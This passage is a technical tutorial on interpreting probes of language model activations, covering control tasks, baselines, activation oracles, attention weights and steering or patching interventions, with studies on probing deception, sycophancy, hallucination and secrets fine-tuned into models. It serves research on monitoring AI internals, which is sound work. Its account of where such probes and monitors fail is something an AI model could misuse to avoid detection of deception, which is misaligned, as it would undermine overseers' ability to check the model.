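Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn without help from the network. They studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. They then defined selectivity as

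$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The probes did about equally well on the real tags, but memorization could explain far more of the MLP's score. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it didn't reliably help.

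Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can identify the word itself more easily from the first layer.

Suppose the exam's questions come from 50 subjects, and a researcher gives each subject a random letter as its control label. Probe 1 predicts the model's real answer in 80% of test cases and the control letter in 35%, so its selectivity is 45 points. Probe 2 reaches 83% and 79%, a selectivity of 4 points. Probe 2 can evidently recognize the subject and memorize 50 letters. It may not have used memorization on the real task, but its 83% accuracy is weaker evidence about the network than probe 1's 80%.

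Control tasks detect when a probe memorizes labels, but not when it computes the property itself. A probe that had learned a general rule for finding primes would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, which follow no rule. Its selectivity would be high even though the probe itself had computed which numbers were prime. So Barez and colleagues overstate what selectivity shows when they write that a high value indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

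Low selectivity can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reads out a property by prompting a language model. The method got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real tags. By this measure it was the least selective method in the paper, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption that a high score on random tags must come from the probe alone. A network that makes words very easy to tell apart also contributes to that score.

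As an alternative to control tasks, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Labels that are hard for a probe to learn take many bits, even if the probe's final accuracy is high.

### Controls for whole sequences

Random tags work for words because the same words recur in the test set, whereas whole texts usually don't. If a researcher gives each question its own random letter and tests on new questions, even a very powerful probe will score at chance. Lee and colleagues' random-label control gave an AUROC of 0.500, which they count among the evidence that their hallucination signal isn't an artefact of length or style. The result suggests that their procedure didn't leak labels, but a probe that relied entirely on style would also score at chance on this control.

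For whole texts, the random control labels therefore have to depend on something that recurs, such as the subject, length or position. If the probe reads partial texts, all prefixes of a response also need the same label.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's reasoning will let the model recover the answer when the researchers copy it into another run. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting the position. The researchers used two controls:

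- The origin control gives all activations at a position the same random label. A probe can learn it only by recognizing where an activation comes from.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The probe can still use position, because each position keeps its success rate, but the labels no longer match individual activations.

The real probes' AUROC exceeded that of the within-position control by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The difference was positive for all 50 probes, so they detected more than position.

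Some labels change from token to token, such as whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. For these, *Refit the Probe* (2026) trains control probes on labels whose entire series has been swapped between texts, so the labels still change in a typical way but belong to the wrong text. On the odd-or-even task, the real probes reached at least 99.97% accuracy, while the control probes stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. On a task with nested brackets, the real probes reached 100% and the control probes about 24%, the accuracy expected from knowing only the position.

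### The same probe on other inputs

The remaining checks replace the network's activations with something that shouldn't contain the state. The probe's design, training data and tuning have to stay the same.

| Baseline | How to run it on whole sequences | What an equally high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | Pool the token vectors from before the first layer | The words alone are enough to predict the label |
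| Untrained network | Pass the same texts through a copy with random weights | The score doesn't depend on what the network learned |
| Another model | Pass the first model's texts through a second model, but keep the first model's labels | The score doesn't depend on a state specific to the first model |
| Text-only classifier | Train it on the same texts, cut at the same tokens | The activations add nothing that a reader of the text couldn't infer |

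A linear attention head on the embedding layer works like a word list. It gives each word a fixed attention score and a fixed value, and it can use word order only through a position slope. It could learn that 29 is often correct but couldn't link 29 to the letter B. A probe at layer 20 might therefore beat the embedding baseline only because the model has linked numbers to letters by then. If the embedding baseline does poorly, a word list can't explain the later probe's result, but this doesn't show that the model has chosen an answer.

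The untrained network is a harder test, because even attention with random weights mixes information from earlier tokens into later activations. With enough training data, a powerful probe may learn the task from these activations too. Hewitt and Liang mention earlier work in which the difference between trained and random networks was clearest when the probes had little training data. Comparing the two networks at several training set sizes is therefore useful.

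Comparing with a second model's activations is most informative when the label is the first model's behaviour. The comparison should focus on questions that the two models answer differently. Han and colleagues' probe usually predicted Qwen3-8B's wrong letter when the model erred, so it wasn't simply solving the questions. But different models often make the same mistakes, and the reasoning may reveal the mistake to any reader. If activations from a second model that read the same reasoning predicted the wrong letters just as well, the result would be weak evidence about Qwen3-8B's own state.

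A text-only classifier should have the same text and training labels as the probe. The language-model monitors described in the previous section did not have both.

A model computes its activations from the text, so any information in them could also be computed from the text and the model's weights. If a probe beats a text-only classifier, the advantage may come from what the weights encode, such as the model's knowledge and tendencies, or the classifier may have been too weak. A fair baseline for an attention probe on a large model would be another large model fine-tuned on the same labels. If the text-only classifier does as well as the probe, the state may still be in the network, but the probe's score is no longer evidence that it is.

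### When a nonlinear probe finds more

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) attribute one of their results in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* to the probe's capacity. They trained small transformers to add two three-digit numbers, written with the units digit first. Some networks wrote the sum digit by digit, and others wrote it as a single token. The researchers expected the digit-by-digit networks to work out only the units digit before starting to write, because training rewards nothing more at that point. To test this, they trained probes to predict each digit of the sum from the activation at the equals sign. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

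The linear probes confirmed the prediction. But in networks that read each number as one token and wrote the sum digit by digit, an MLP probe also predicted the tens and hundreds digits better than chance at two middle layers. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the MLP probe was partly doing the addition itself, because the effect disappeared by the last layer and the linear probes didn't show it.

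This is plausible, because when a whole number is one token, attention may bring all three of its digits to the equals sign at once, and a nonlinear probe could then add them. But neither of the two reasons is decisive, since a network can compute something and overwrite it later, and a linear probe can miss information in a nonlinear form. For networks that wrote the sum as one token, the researchers take the MLP's advantage on the units digit as a sign of nonlinear representation. They therefore explain the same kind of gap in two ways, depending on what each network needed to compute. Running the MLP probe on an untrained copy of the network would test more directly whether the probe is doing the addition.

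### Language models that answer questions about activations

The most powerful probe so far is a complete language model that takes in another model's activations and answers questions about them. In *Meta-Models*, Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, phi-2, to answer yes-or-no questions about the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it on topics such as sentiment and language, then tested whether it could tell when Llama was lying.

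When trained only on movie reviews, the meta-model was right 75% of the time. Adding training data on emotions and language identification reduced this to about 50%, which is chance. Without training, it was right about 20% of the time, probably because it often gave no usable answer. Each figure is a rough average of two runs. The paper also claims better generalization than ordinary probes, but its main results compare meta-models only with each other.

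The same year, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open questions about activations, and fine-tuned a language model to do it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the training to more varied data. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine, the target model, and works as follows:

1. Run the target model on a text and save its activations from one layer, at one or more positions.
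2. Give the oracle a prompt with the layer's number, a placeholder token for each saved activation, and a question.
3. After the oracle's second layer, add each saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The third step rescales v to the length of h:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

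This keeps activations from different layers at a similar scale. It also discards the length of v, so the oracle can't use any information the length contained.

The training set has about a million examples. In some, the oracle answers questions about the target model's instructions or classifies a text. In others, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the saved activations. Researchers score an oracle by comparing its written answers with known ones.

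#### Why the worry is greatest here

An oracle can do well without reading any state of the target model, by reconstructing the text from the activations and then answering the question with its own knowledge. Researchers call this text inversion. Part of the oracle's training rewards reconstructing text, because the oracle has to predict the preceding tokens. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

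*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compares a LatentQA decoder that reads Llama-3.1-8B's activations with a text-only baseline, an ordinary copy of Llama that reads the text instead. On factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, both were right 64% of the time, averaged over six categories. With Ministral-8B, the decoder was right 61% of the time and the text-only baseline 68%.

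Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. This copy also averaged 64%, though it did better than the decoder in some categories and worse in others. The activations therefore contained enough of the text to explain the decoder's average score. When the researchers gave the decoder knowledge that the target model lacked, the decoder often answered from its own knowledge.

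A better test is whether the probe can recover information that isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues ran this test on models that had learned a secret during fine-tuning. In one game, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. In another test, the models had learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the prompt contained only a name. The oracles were right about 14% of the time for three open models, compared with 5% without oracle training, and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5.

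Text inversion can't easily explain these results, because the oracle never trained on the fine-tuned models and had no other access to the new facts. A third task gives weaker evidence because its prompt contained the secret instruction in base64, a simple encoding, so an oracle could recover the encoded text and might then decode it itself. The oracle scored 59% on that task, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals.

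Oracles can thus read some information that is only in the target model's weights, but Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracles often give wrong answers with no sign of uncertainty. A fluent answer can also look more trustworthy than a probability of 0.6 from an ordinary probe. Before relying on an oracle, a user should at least ask the same question of a model that has only the text.

### What the attention weights show

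Each token contributes its weight times its value to an attention probe's output, so the weights alone are a poor guide to which tokens the probe used. For example, if three tokens all have a value of 2, the output is 2 whether the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 or one third each.

Even the contributions can mislead. In this example, the first token contributes 1.6 of the total of 2 with the uneven weights, yet leaving it out would change nothing, because the other two would still average 2. A better measure is how much the output A changes when the probe ignores token j, which has weight a_j and value v_j:

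$$A - A_{\text{without } j} = \frac{a_j\,(v_j - A)}{1 - a_j}$$

A token matters by this measure only if it has a substantial weight and its value differs from the current output. In the three-token example from the section on how the probe works, the middle token has a weight of 0.787 and a value of 3, and the output is 2.15. Removing that token would change the output to −1, a difference of 3.15.

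Neither measure shows where the information came from. Suppose the probe gives most of its weight to the full stop after "So it can't be C". The activation there may contain the content of that sentence, or a conclusion that the model reached 200 tokens earlier and carried forward. The weight only shows where the probe read the information. A researcher has to change the text and run the model again to find out which words matter.

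EleutherAI looked at the texts on which single-head probes scored highest and found the attention patterns "sometimes illuminating". On a dataset of short biographies, for instance, attention focused on words related to gender. This would be expected if the label were gender, but would suggest a shortcut if the label were occupation. High-scoring texts may not be typical, since they are likely to contain the clearest evidence. The weights also generally became more spread out with more heads, which makes it harder to single out one token.

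Researchers debated this question before attention probes existed. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied text classifiers with an attention layer. They often found very different attention weights that left a trained classifier's prediction almost unchanged, and concluded that the weights don't explain the prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without requiring a trained model to produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to use different weights, it was harder to keep the predictions the same. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

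Two checks are useful for attention probes. The first is to compare the attention probe with a mean probe. If the mean probe does as well, the learned weights aren't needed and explain little. The second is to train attention probes with different random seeds. If they reach the same accuracy but give the most weight to different tokens, no single set of weights should be taken to show where the evidence is.

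### Transfer to other datasets

A probe that learned a shortcut will usually fail on data where the shortcut doesn't work. Testing the probe on a new dataset is therefore a useful check, although both datasets can contain the same shortcut.

In an early large test, *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) trained about 1,500 linear probes to detect true statements in Llama-2-13b-chat, using 18 datasets, and tested each probe on all of them. The results were encouraging. Among probes in the middle and later layers, 36% averaged more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probes trained directly on the target data, and the best averaged 92.8%.

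Even guessing can score high on this measure. If the best probe on a yes-or-no dataset is 60% accurate, guessing is 50% accurate and so scores 83%. The datasets also clustered by the research paper they came from, which suggests that shared formats helped. Lee and colleagues later corrected the difference between the class averages for noise, which improved results on familiar data but worsened them on new data, perhaps because the noise was specific to one dataset.

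More recent results are mixed. According to Lee and colleagues, Hadas Orgad and colleagues found in 2025 that detectors of this kind don't transfer to new datasets without further training. Lee and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Bhatnagar and colleagues, which reports that detectors did transfer between datasets of answers the models wrote themselves.

In their study of existing texts, Lee and colleagues compared the directions that separate correct from hallucinated texts in each of three datasets. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Between datasets it averaged 0.12, which is low but well above the 0.013 expected for random directions. When they split one dataset, TruthfulQA, into two halves with different topics, the cosine between the two halves' directions was 0.85.

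The paper presents this contrast as evidence that different types of hallucination have different directions, and that quirks of the datasets aren't the main cause. But both halves of TruthfulQA have the same format, writing style and labelling rules, so a probe that relied on any of these would also find similar directions in the two halves. The comparison can't separate the two explanations. A stronger test would use the same type of hallucination in datasets from different sources.

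Lee and colleagues also adapted probes on Mistral-7B to a new dataset, using 500 labelled examples from it. The adapted probes had an average AUROC of 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on the target dataset. This is less than half of the possible improvement over guessing, although the paper describes the recovery as rapid. A probe trained on the 500 new examples alone is an important comparison, because if it does as well, the original training added nothing.

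A probe can also fail to transfer because the same label covers different things in the two datasets. A false statement about a common misconception and an unsupported claim in a conversation may both count as hallucinations, but the model may process them differently. A probe trained to detect one may therefore correctly read a state that is irrelevant to the other.

### When the probe finds nothing

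A probe that scores at chance doesn't show that the state is absent. There are several other explanations:

- The network stores the state in a form that the probe can't read. Baeumel and colleagues also tried a probe that looks for digits arranged in a circle. It failed on networks that read and wrote whole numbers as single tokens, although these networks got 85% of the sums right. The researchers conclude that the digits were there in another format.
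- The labels don't record the state. Suppose a model sometimes doubts the doctor who recommends antibiotics for the flu, but agrees every time. If the label is whether the model agrees, it is always "yes", and no probe can learn to detect the doubt from it.
- The probe or its training doesn't work. As described earlier, a learning rate that is too small can be enough to keep a probe at chance.

*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) illustrates the last problem. The researchers wanted to compare their method with a LatentQA decoder but couldn't get the decoder to work from the released code. They reported no score for it because the results of a broken decoder would have looked exactly like a real failure of LatentQA, which would have favoured their own method.

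In one experiment, researchers inserted averaged activations from a document into a prompt for Qwen3-4B, without training a decoder. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. When the prompt started like a scientific abstract, the continuation contained information about the topic. The wording of the first prompt alone could therefore have led to the false conclusion that the activations contained no information about the topic.

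A more flexible probe can rule out some formats that a linear probe would miss. In *Refit the Probe*, a linear probe for nesting depth scored only 0.560 at one layer of a transformer, and an MLP probe scored 0.525. The MLP probe reached 0.969 on networks with a different training target, so it was able to learn such tasks. The linear probe's low score is therefore unlikely to be due to its linearity, though the network could still encode depth in a format too complex for the MLP probe.

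The size of the test set matters too. If a probe gets 25 of 100 four-option questions right, its true accuracy could plausibly be as high as 33%. With 2,000 questions and the same 25% score, a true accuracy above 27% would be unlikely.

The most useful addition to a negative result is a positive control, a similar case in which the state has to be present. Baeumel and colleagues repeated their addition experiment with numbers in the usual order. The first digit of the sum then depends on carries from later digits, so the network has to work out something about those digits before it starts writing. In networks that read whole numbers and wrote single digits, the linear probe's accuracy on the second digit rose from 12% to 69%. Because the probe could find later digits when the task required them, its earlier failure is much better evidence that the networks hadn't computed those digits.

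## Testing whether the network uses the decoded state

A probe can pass every check in the previous section even if the network does not use the decoded state. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations during a run, compute the later layers from the changed values, and see whether the output changes.

### Removing, adding and copying

Let x be an activation and u a direction of length 1, such as a probe's value vector divided by its own length. The dot product x·u measures how much of u the activation contains. There are three common interventions:

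- Removal subtracts that component: x′ = x − (x·u)u.
- Addition, also called steering, pushes the activation along u: x′ = x + cu. The number c sets the strength, and a negative c pushes the other way.
- Copying, also called patching, replaces the activation with one from another run, the donor: x′ = x_donor. A narrower version copies only the component along u: x′ = x + (x_donor·u − x·u)u.

If the activation is (2, 3) and the direction is u = (0, 1), removing the component along u gives (2, 0), and adding 2u gives (2, 5). If the donor's activation is (0, −1), copying all of it gives (0, −1), and copying only its component along u gives (2, −1).

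Any large change can disrupt a model, so each intervention needs a comparison. When the intervention removes a direction u from an activation x, the usual comparison removes a random direction r instead. But an activation of 4,096 numbers typically has only about 1/64 of its length along a random direction, and it may have much more along u. In that case, removing r is a far smaller change than removing u. A fairer control subtracts a vector along r that is as long as the component removed along u, giving x − (x·u)r.

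Researchers who add a vector to the activations should test several strengths, both adding and subtracting it, and compare the results with those from random vectors of the same length. They should also measure performance on an unrelated task, such as arithmetic. If adding a vector meant to promote answer B makes the model choose B more often but also ruins its arithmetic, the vector may have damaged the model in a way that happens to favour B.

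If the model normally answers B, copying in an activation from another question that it answers with B should leave the answer unchanged, while copying one from a question it answers with C should change the answer to C. Copying an activation from a randomly chosen input shows how often the answer changes just because the activation doesn't fit the rest of the text.

### The value vector and the query vector

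An attention probe has two learned vectors, so it isn't obvious which to use as u. The gradient of the probe's output f shows how a small change to one token's activation affects f.

Changing x_j has two effects on f = Σ a_k (v·x_k). It changes the token's own value, which contributes a_j v to the gradient. It also changes the token's attention score s_j, and through the softmax every token's weight. The weight a_j changes at the rate a_j(1 − a_j), and every other weight a_k at the rate −a_k a_j. Multiplying these rates by the values and adding them up gives

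$$\sum_k \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial s_j}\,(v\cdot x_k) = a_j\,(v\cdot x_j) - a_j\sum_k a_k\,(v\cdot x_k) = a_j\,(v\cdot x_j - f)$$

Since s_j = q·x_j, this term points along q, and the full gradient is

$$\nabla_{x_j} f = a_j\left[\,v + (v\cdot x_j - f)\,q\,\right]$$

In the three-token example used earlier, the middle token has a weight of 0.787 and a value of 3, and the output is 2.15. The output's gradient with respect to the middle token is 0.79 v + 0.67 q. Each outer token has a weight of 0.107 and a value of −1, so its gradient is 0.11 v − 0.34 q. For the outer tokens, a change along q affects the output about three times as much as a change along v. Moving an outer token along q lowers the output because it increases the weight of a token whose value is low.

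Changing a token's activation along v alters the value it contributes, while changing it along q alters how much attention it gets. Adding one unit of q to the middle token raises the probe's output from 2.15 to 2.64, even though the token's value is still 3. Removing the q component from all three tokens makes every attention score zero, so the probe becomes a mean probe and its output falls to 0.33, again with the values unchanged. A change in the probe's output therefore doesn't confirm that an intervention changed the state.

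This separation is exact only because q and v are at right angles in the example. In a trained probe, a push along q usually changes the values a little too. To test attention alone, a researcher can first subtract the part of q that lies along v.

Many steering experiments add the same vector, cu, at every position. This shifts all attention scores by the same amount, so the weights don't change, and the output changes by exactly c(v·u). The gradients in the example confirm this, since the v terms add up to 1 over the three tokens and the q terms cancel. For a probe with one head, the value vector is therefore the steering direction that changes the reading most. With several heads, it is the sum of the value vectors. With an MLP in front of the heads, no fixed direction has the largest effect on every text.

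All of this describes the probe. Whether the network responds to the same direction has to come from experiments.

### Do the best-reading probes steer best?

In October 2026, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* tested directions for both probing and steering in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The behaviours were deception, awareness of high stakes, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim.

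The researchers steered with the attention probe's value vector, averaged over three copies of the probe trained from different random seeds. They compared it with the weights of a logistic regression on mean activations and with the difference between the two classes' mean activations. They steered five neighbouring layers at once and computed a separate direction for each. They used seven strengths from −2 to 2, where a strength of 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour to the same point along the direction as the average activation with it.

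The main measure is the model's own judgement of a conversation. The model reads a transcript that doesn't show the behaviour and has to say whether it does. The researchers steer only the transcript's tokens and record P, the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no":

$$\text{effect} = \frac{P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{without}}}{P_{\text{with}} - P_{\text{without}}}$$

Here, P_with and P_without are the averages for unsteered transcripts with and without the behaviour. An effect of 0 means steering changed nothing, and 1 means the model judged the steered transcripts like real examples of the behaviour. The table shows results on two datasets that differ from the training data, one of role-play scenarios for deception and one of real conversations for high stakes.

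| Direction | Deception: AUROC | Deception: effect at strength 2 | High stakes: AUROC | High stakes: effect at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.04 | 0.774 | 0.32 |
| Attention probe | 0.657 | 0.21 | 0.755 | 0.68 |
| Difference of means | 0.654 | 0.35 | 0.737 | 1.34 |

The methods' ranking for steering is the reverse of their ranking for reading, although the attention probe and the difference of means were almost tied at reading deception. One likely reason is that a probe that reads a state well also uses entries that only cancel noise. In the earlier example of an error signal mixed with a question's difficulty, the best probe had weights of 1 and −1. Steering along those weights would also change the second entry, which holds only the difficulty.

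Sycophancy was an exception to the pattern. Of the three directions the researchers steered with, the attention probe's detected sycophancy best (AUROC 0.861) and also had the most consistent steering effect, which rose from −1.28 at strength −2 to 0.77 at strength 2. The sycophantic and honest replies differed mainly in the final answer word. In one example, the attention probe gave that word 38% of its weight, whereas averaging dilutes it with words that both replies share. A difference of means computed at the last token alone detected sycophancy slightly better (0.879), but the researchers didn't steer with it.

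They also had the model write its own replies under steering, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how strongly each reply showed the behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10. On the new datasets, these ratings hardly changed. The difference of means, which had an effect of 1.34 on judgements about high stakes, raised the rating only from 1.67 to 2.38. For sycophancy, the same method at strength 1 raised the rating from about 1 to 9.42, but the replies became much less coherent, and the effect on the model's judgement was −0.92. So steering changed the model's judgements of other texts more reliably than its own behaviour, and anyone claiming that the network uses a state should specify which output the state affects.

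The study's design limits the comparison between directions in two ways. It didn't include a random direction, so it doesn't show how much effect any push of similar size would have. The same strength may also produce a shorter push along some directions than others. For any direction other than the difference of means, a strength of 1 can match the two classes only along that direction, which takes a shorter push. At 60 degrees to the difference of means, the push would be half as long. This could explain part of logistic regression's weak steering.

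The best layers for reading and steering also differed. The researchers read high stakes at layer 20 and sycophancy at layer 19, but steering worked best at layers 6 to 10 for both. By layer 20, the network may already have used the information, so a change there could come too late to affect the output even if the network uses the state.

### What the probe needs and what the model uses

When Lee and colleagues removed the mean difference between correct and hallucinated texts from stored activations, a linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.499. This shows only that a linear probe needs that difference, not that the model uses it, because they changed the activations after the run had ended, when the change could no longer affect the model's output.

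In a separate experiment, they tested the model itself by adding the mean difference, scaled to length 1, to Qwen2.5-7B's activations at layer 18 while it processed questions from TruthfulQA. The strengths ranged from −2 to 2. They measured how often the model gave the true answer a higher probability than all the false ones. This share changed by 5.8 percentage points over the range of strengths. Ten random directions of the same length gave shares between 32.1% and 34.2%. The mean difference gave a higher share than all ten at one end of the range and a lower share than all ten at the other.

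This is reasonable evidence that the direction affects the model's answers, because the experiment tested several strengths and included random directions of equal size. However, it covered only one model and one dataset. The paper is also inconsistent about the sign, since it defines the direction as pointing from correct to hallucinated texts but describes adding it as a push away from hallucination.

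Steering with the logistic regression weights had a weaker effect, with shares between 32.5% and 33.0%, well within the range for random directions. Yet logistic regression decoded the state much better, with an AUROC of 0.943 on this model and dataset compared with 0.815 for the mean difference. The method that decoded better was also less effective for steering in the cases of deception and high stakes.

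### Probing and copying in models that track a state

Interventions are easiest to interpret when researchers know exactly which state a model has to track. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small language models to track the order of three or five objects through up to 100 reshuffles and give the current order after each one.

The researchers trained linear probes on single activations to predict the current order and its parity, which is whether it takes an even or odd number of two-object swaps to produce that order. For the copying experiment, they changed the first reshuffle in a series, which changes the final order. They then ran the model on the changed series but replaced the activations at one layer, from the start up to some position, with those from the original run.

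To measure the result, let D be the log probability of the original final order minus that of the changed one. The share of the difference that copying restores is

$$\frac{D_{\text{copied}} - D_{\text{changed}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{changed}}}$$

If D is 4 in the original run, −4 in the changed run and 2 after copying, the share is 6/8, or 0.75.

The models learned one of two methods, and sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which. In the first, each layer combines neighbouring results, so three layers are enough for eight reshuffles. The probe's accuracy on the current order rose roughly exponentially with depth, as expected with this method. The copying results also fit this method. At deeper layers, the researchers could replace longer stretches at the start of the series without affecting the final answer, because the relevant information had already moved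 to later positions.

In the second method, the model works out parity in its early layers and the rest of the order afterwards. The parity probe succeeded early in these models. Copying at intermediate layers also led to predicted orders with the wrong parity, which is the specific error one would expect if the model used parity separately. Together, the probe and the intervention are much stronger evidence than either alone because they support the same claim about the same part of the computation.

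In models that used the first method, the parity probe failed at every layer, or at every layer except the last. Yet a probe could decode the full order, which determines the parity. A linear probe can therefore fail to decode a property even when another linear probe can decode everything needed to compute it.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a different method could produce the same probing and copying results, so the match doesn't prove that a model uses either of these two. Their results suggest that an attention probe reading all positions at a deep layer might decode the order from early positions that no longer affect the final answer. Researchers should therefore test the positions the probe weights most, because a change at the last token gives little evidence about them.

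### An answer that the model encodes but doesn't give

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, studied cases where a probe and the model disagree. Each prompt described a world that contradicts common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked a yes-or-no question about cause and effect. In nine models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, a linear probe on the last token recovered the answer supported by the text for at least 97% of 80 questions. The models' own answers were right 35% to 53% of the time. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's label partly reflects the format of the question, so the 97% may overstate how often the models had computed the answer.

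To test whether the model uses this information, they applied all three kinds of intervention to layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B. They derived the direction for these interventions from pairs of prompts that asked about cause and effect in opposite orders.

| Intervention | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the direction | the difference between paired prompts' next-word predictions falls by 96% | random direction: rises by 1% |
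| Set the component along it to a high value | "yes" answers go from 54 to 57 of 80 | random direction: stays at 54 |
| Copy the whole activation from a correctly answered question | 24 of 42 wrong answers become right | random donor: 13 of 42 |

Ding and Zhang conclude that the model uses the direction, although changing it alone doesn't flip the answer. The change barely affected the number of "yes" answers. That count is a better measure than accuracy here, because pushing every question towards "yes" would correct some answers and spoil others.

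The copying result is weaker evidence than it seems because layer 27 is the model's last layer. After it, a fixed calculation turns the last token's activation into probabilities for the next word. If the copy replaces the layer's output, as the paper's description suggests, the model has to give the donor's answer, whatever it computed from its own prompt. The 24 corrected answers would then be the cases where the donor's answer was also right for the new question.

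Removing the direction has a similar problem. The direction captures the largest differences between the paired activations, so removing it just before the output should make the paired predictions more alike. The removal also doesn't test the state that the probe decoded, because the probe worked best at layer 8 in this model and the removed direction wasn't the probe's own. A more direct test would change the activations along the probe's direction at layer 8 and count how many yes-or-no answers flip.

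Another experiment varies the question format and leaves the activations unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly between two stated causal directions, labeled A and B, on all 80 questions, but it was right on only 17.5% of them when asked for a yes or no. The correct choice between the two directions appears to have been A every time, so a preference for A could have helped. But when the options were "A. Yes" and "B. No", the model chose the correct option, again A, only about 38% of the time. A general preference for A is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the model probably can use the information when the format suits it.

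### When the output doesn't change

If an intervention leaves the output unchanged, the network may still use the state. Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, built small networks that make this easy to see. Each answer has to pass through two whole numbers from 0 to 15, z₂ and z₃:

$$z_3 = (5z_2 + d) \bmod 16, \qquad \text{answer} = z_3 \bmod 8$$

where d is part of the input. With d = 1 and z₂ = 4, z₃ is 5 and the answer is 5. Replacing z₂ with 12 changes z₃ to 13, but the answer is still 5. The network has no route to the answer except through z₂, yet this intervention doesn't affect the output. Replacing z₂ with 5 instead would change the answer to 2. Researchers should therefore try several replacements and also check whether activations in later layers respond.

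Redundant copies of a state can similarly hide the network's use of it. Suppose a network stores its leaning towards B in two directions, each with a value of 1, and answers B if their sum is above 0.5. Removing either direction leaves a sum of 1, so the answer changes only if both are removed. Tom McGrath and colleagues reported a related effect in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), where later layers of a language model partly compensated after they disabled one attention layer.

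Incomplete removal is a particular concern with attention probes, because the state may be present at many tokens. Changing only the token with the most attention weight leaves any other copies intact. It is better to remove the direction at every position and then train a new probe on the changed activations. If the new probe still decodes the state, the removal was incomplete, and an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the state.

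Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes some of these copies. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the probe's direction from the activations, and repeated this until a linear probe could no longer detect the property. Then they measured how much worse the language model BERT became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy in decoding a property was a poor predictor of how much removing that property worsened BERT's predictions.

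Abhinav Kumar, Chenhao Tan and Amit Sharma argued in 2022 that repeated removal takes out too much, because a probe's direction also contains features that merely correlate with the property, and removing them can damage information the model needs for other purposes. LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, reduces this damage by making the smallest change to the activations that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the property. The network could still read the property nonlinearly after this change.

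### When the output changes for the wrong reason

Interventions can also make a network seem to use a state when it doesn't. Strong steering can produce activations that never occur in normal runs, and the model's response to them may reveal little about how it usually works. In the October 2026 steering study, steering with the difference of means for sycophancy reduced the coherence rating to 1, the lowest possible, at strengths of both 2 and −2. Copying a whole activation from a real run is safer, although it may still not fit the text around it.

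Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described a subtler problem in 2023. Copying along a single direction can activate a pathway that is dormant in normal runs. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 if the model leans towards B and −1 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in normal runs, but later layers would respond if it changed.

The direction u = (1, 1)/√2 weights both entries equally. A probe along u decodes the leaning perfectly, because the second entry is always 0. Copying the component along u from a donor with activation (1, 0) into a run with (−1, 0) adds (1, 1), and the result is (0, 1). The second entry is now active and the output changes, even though the network never used the leaning. Copying the donor's whole activation, (1, 0), leaves the output unchanged, which shows that the leaning did not cause the change.

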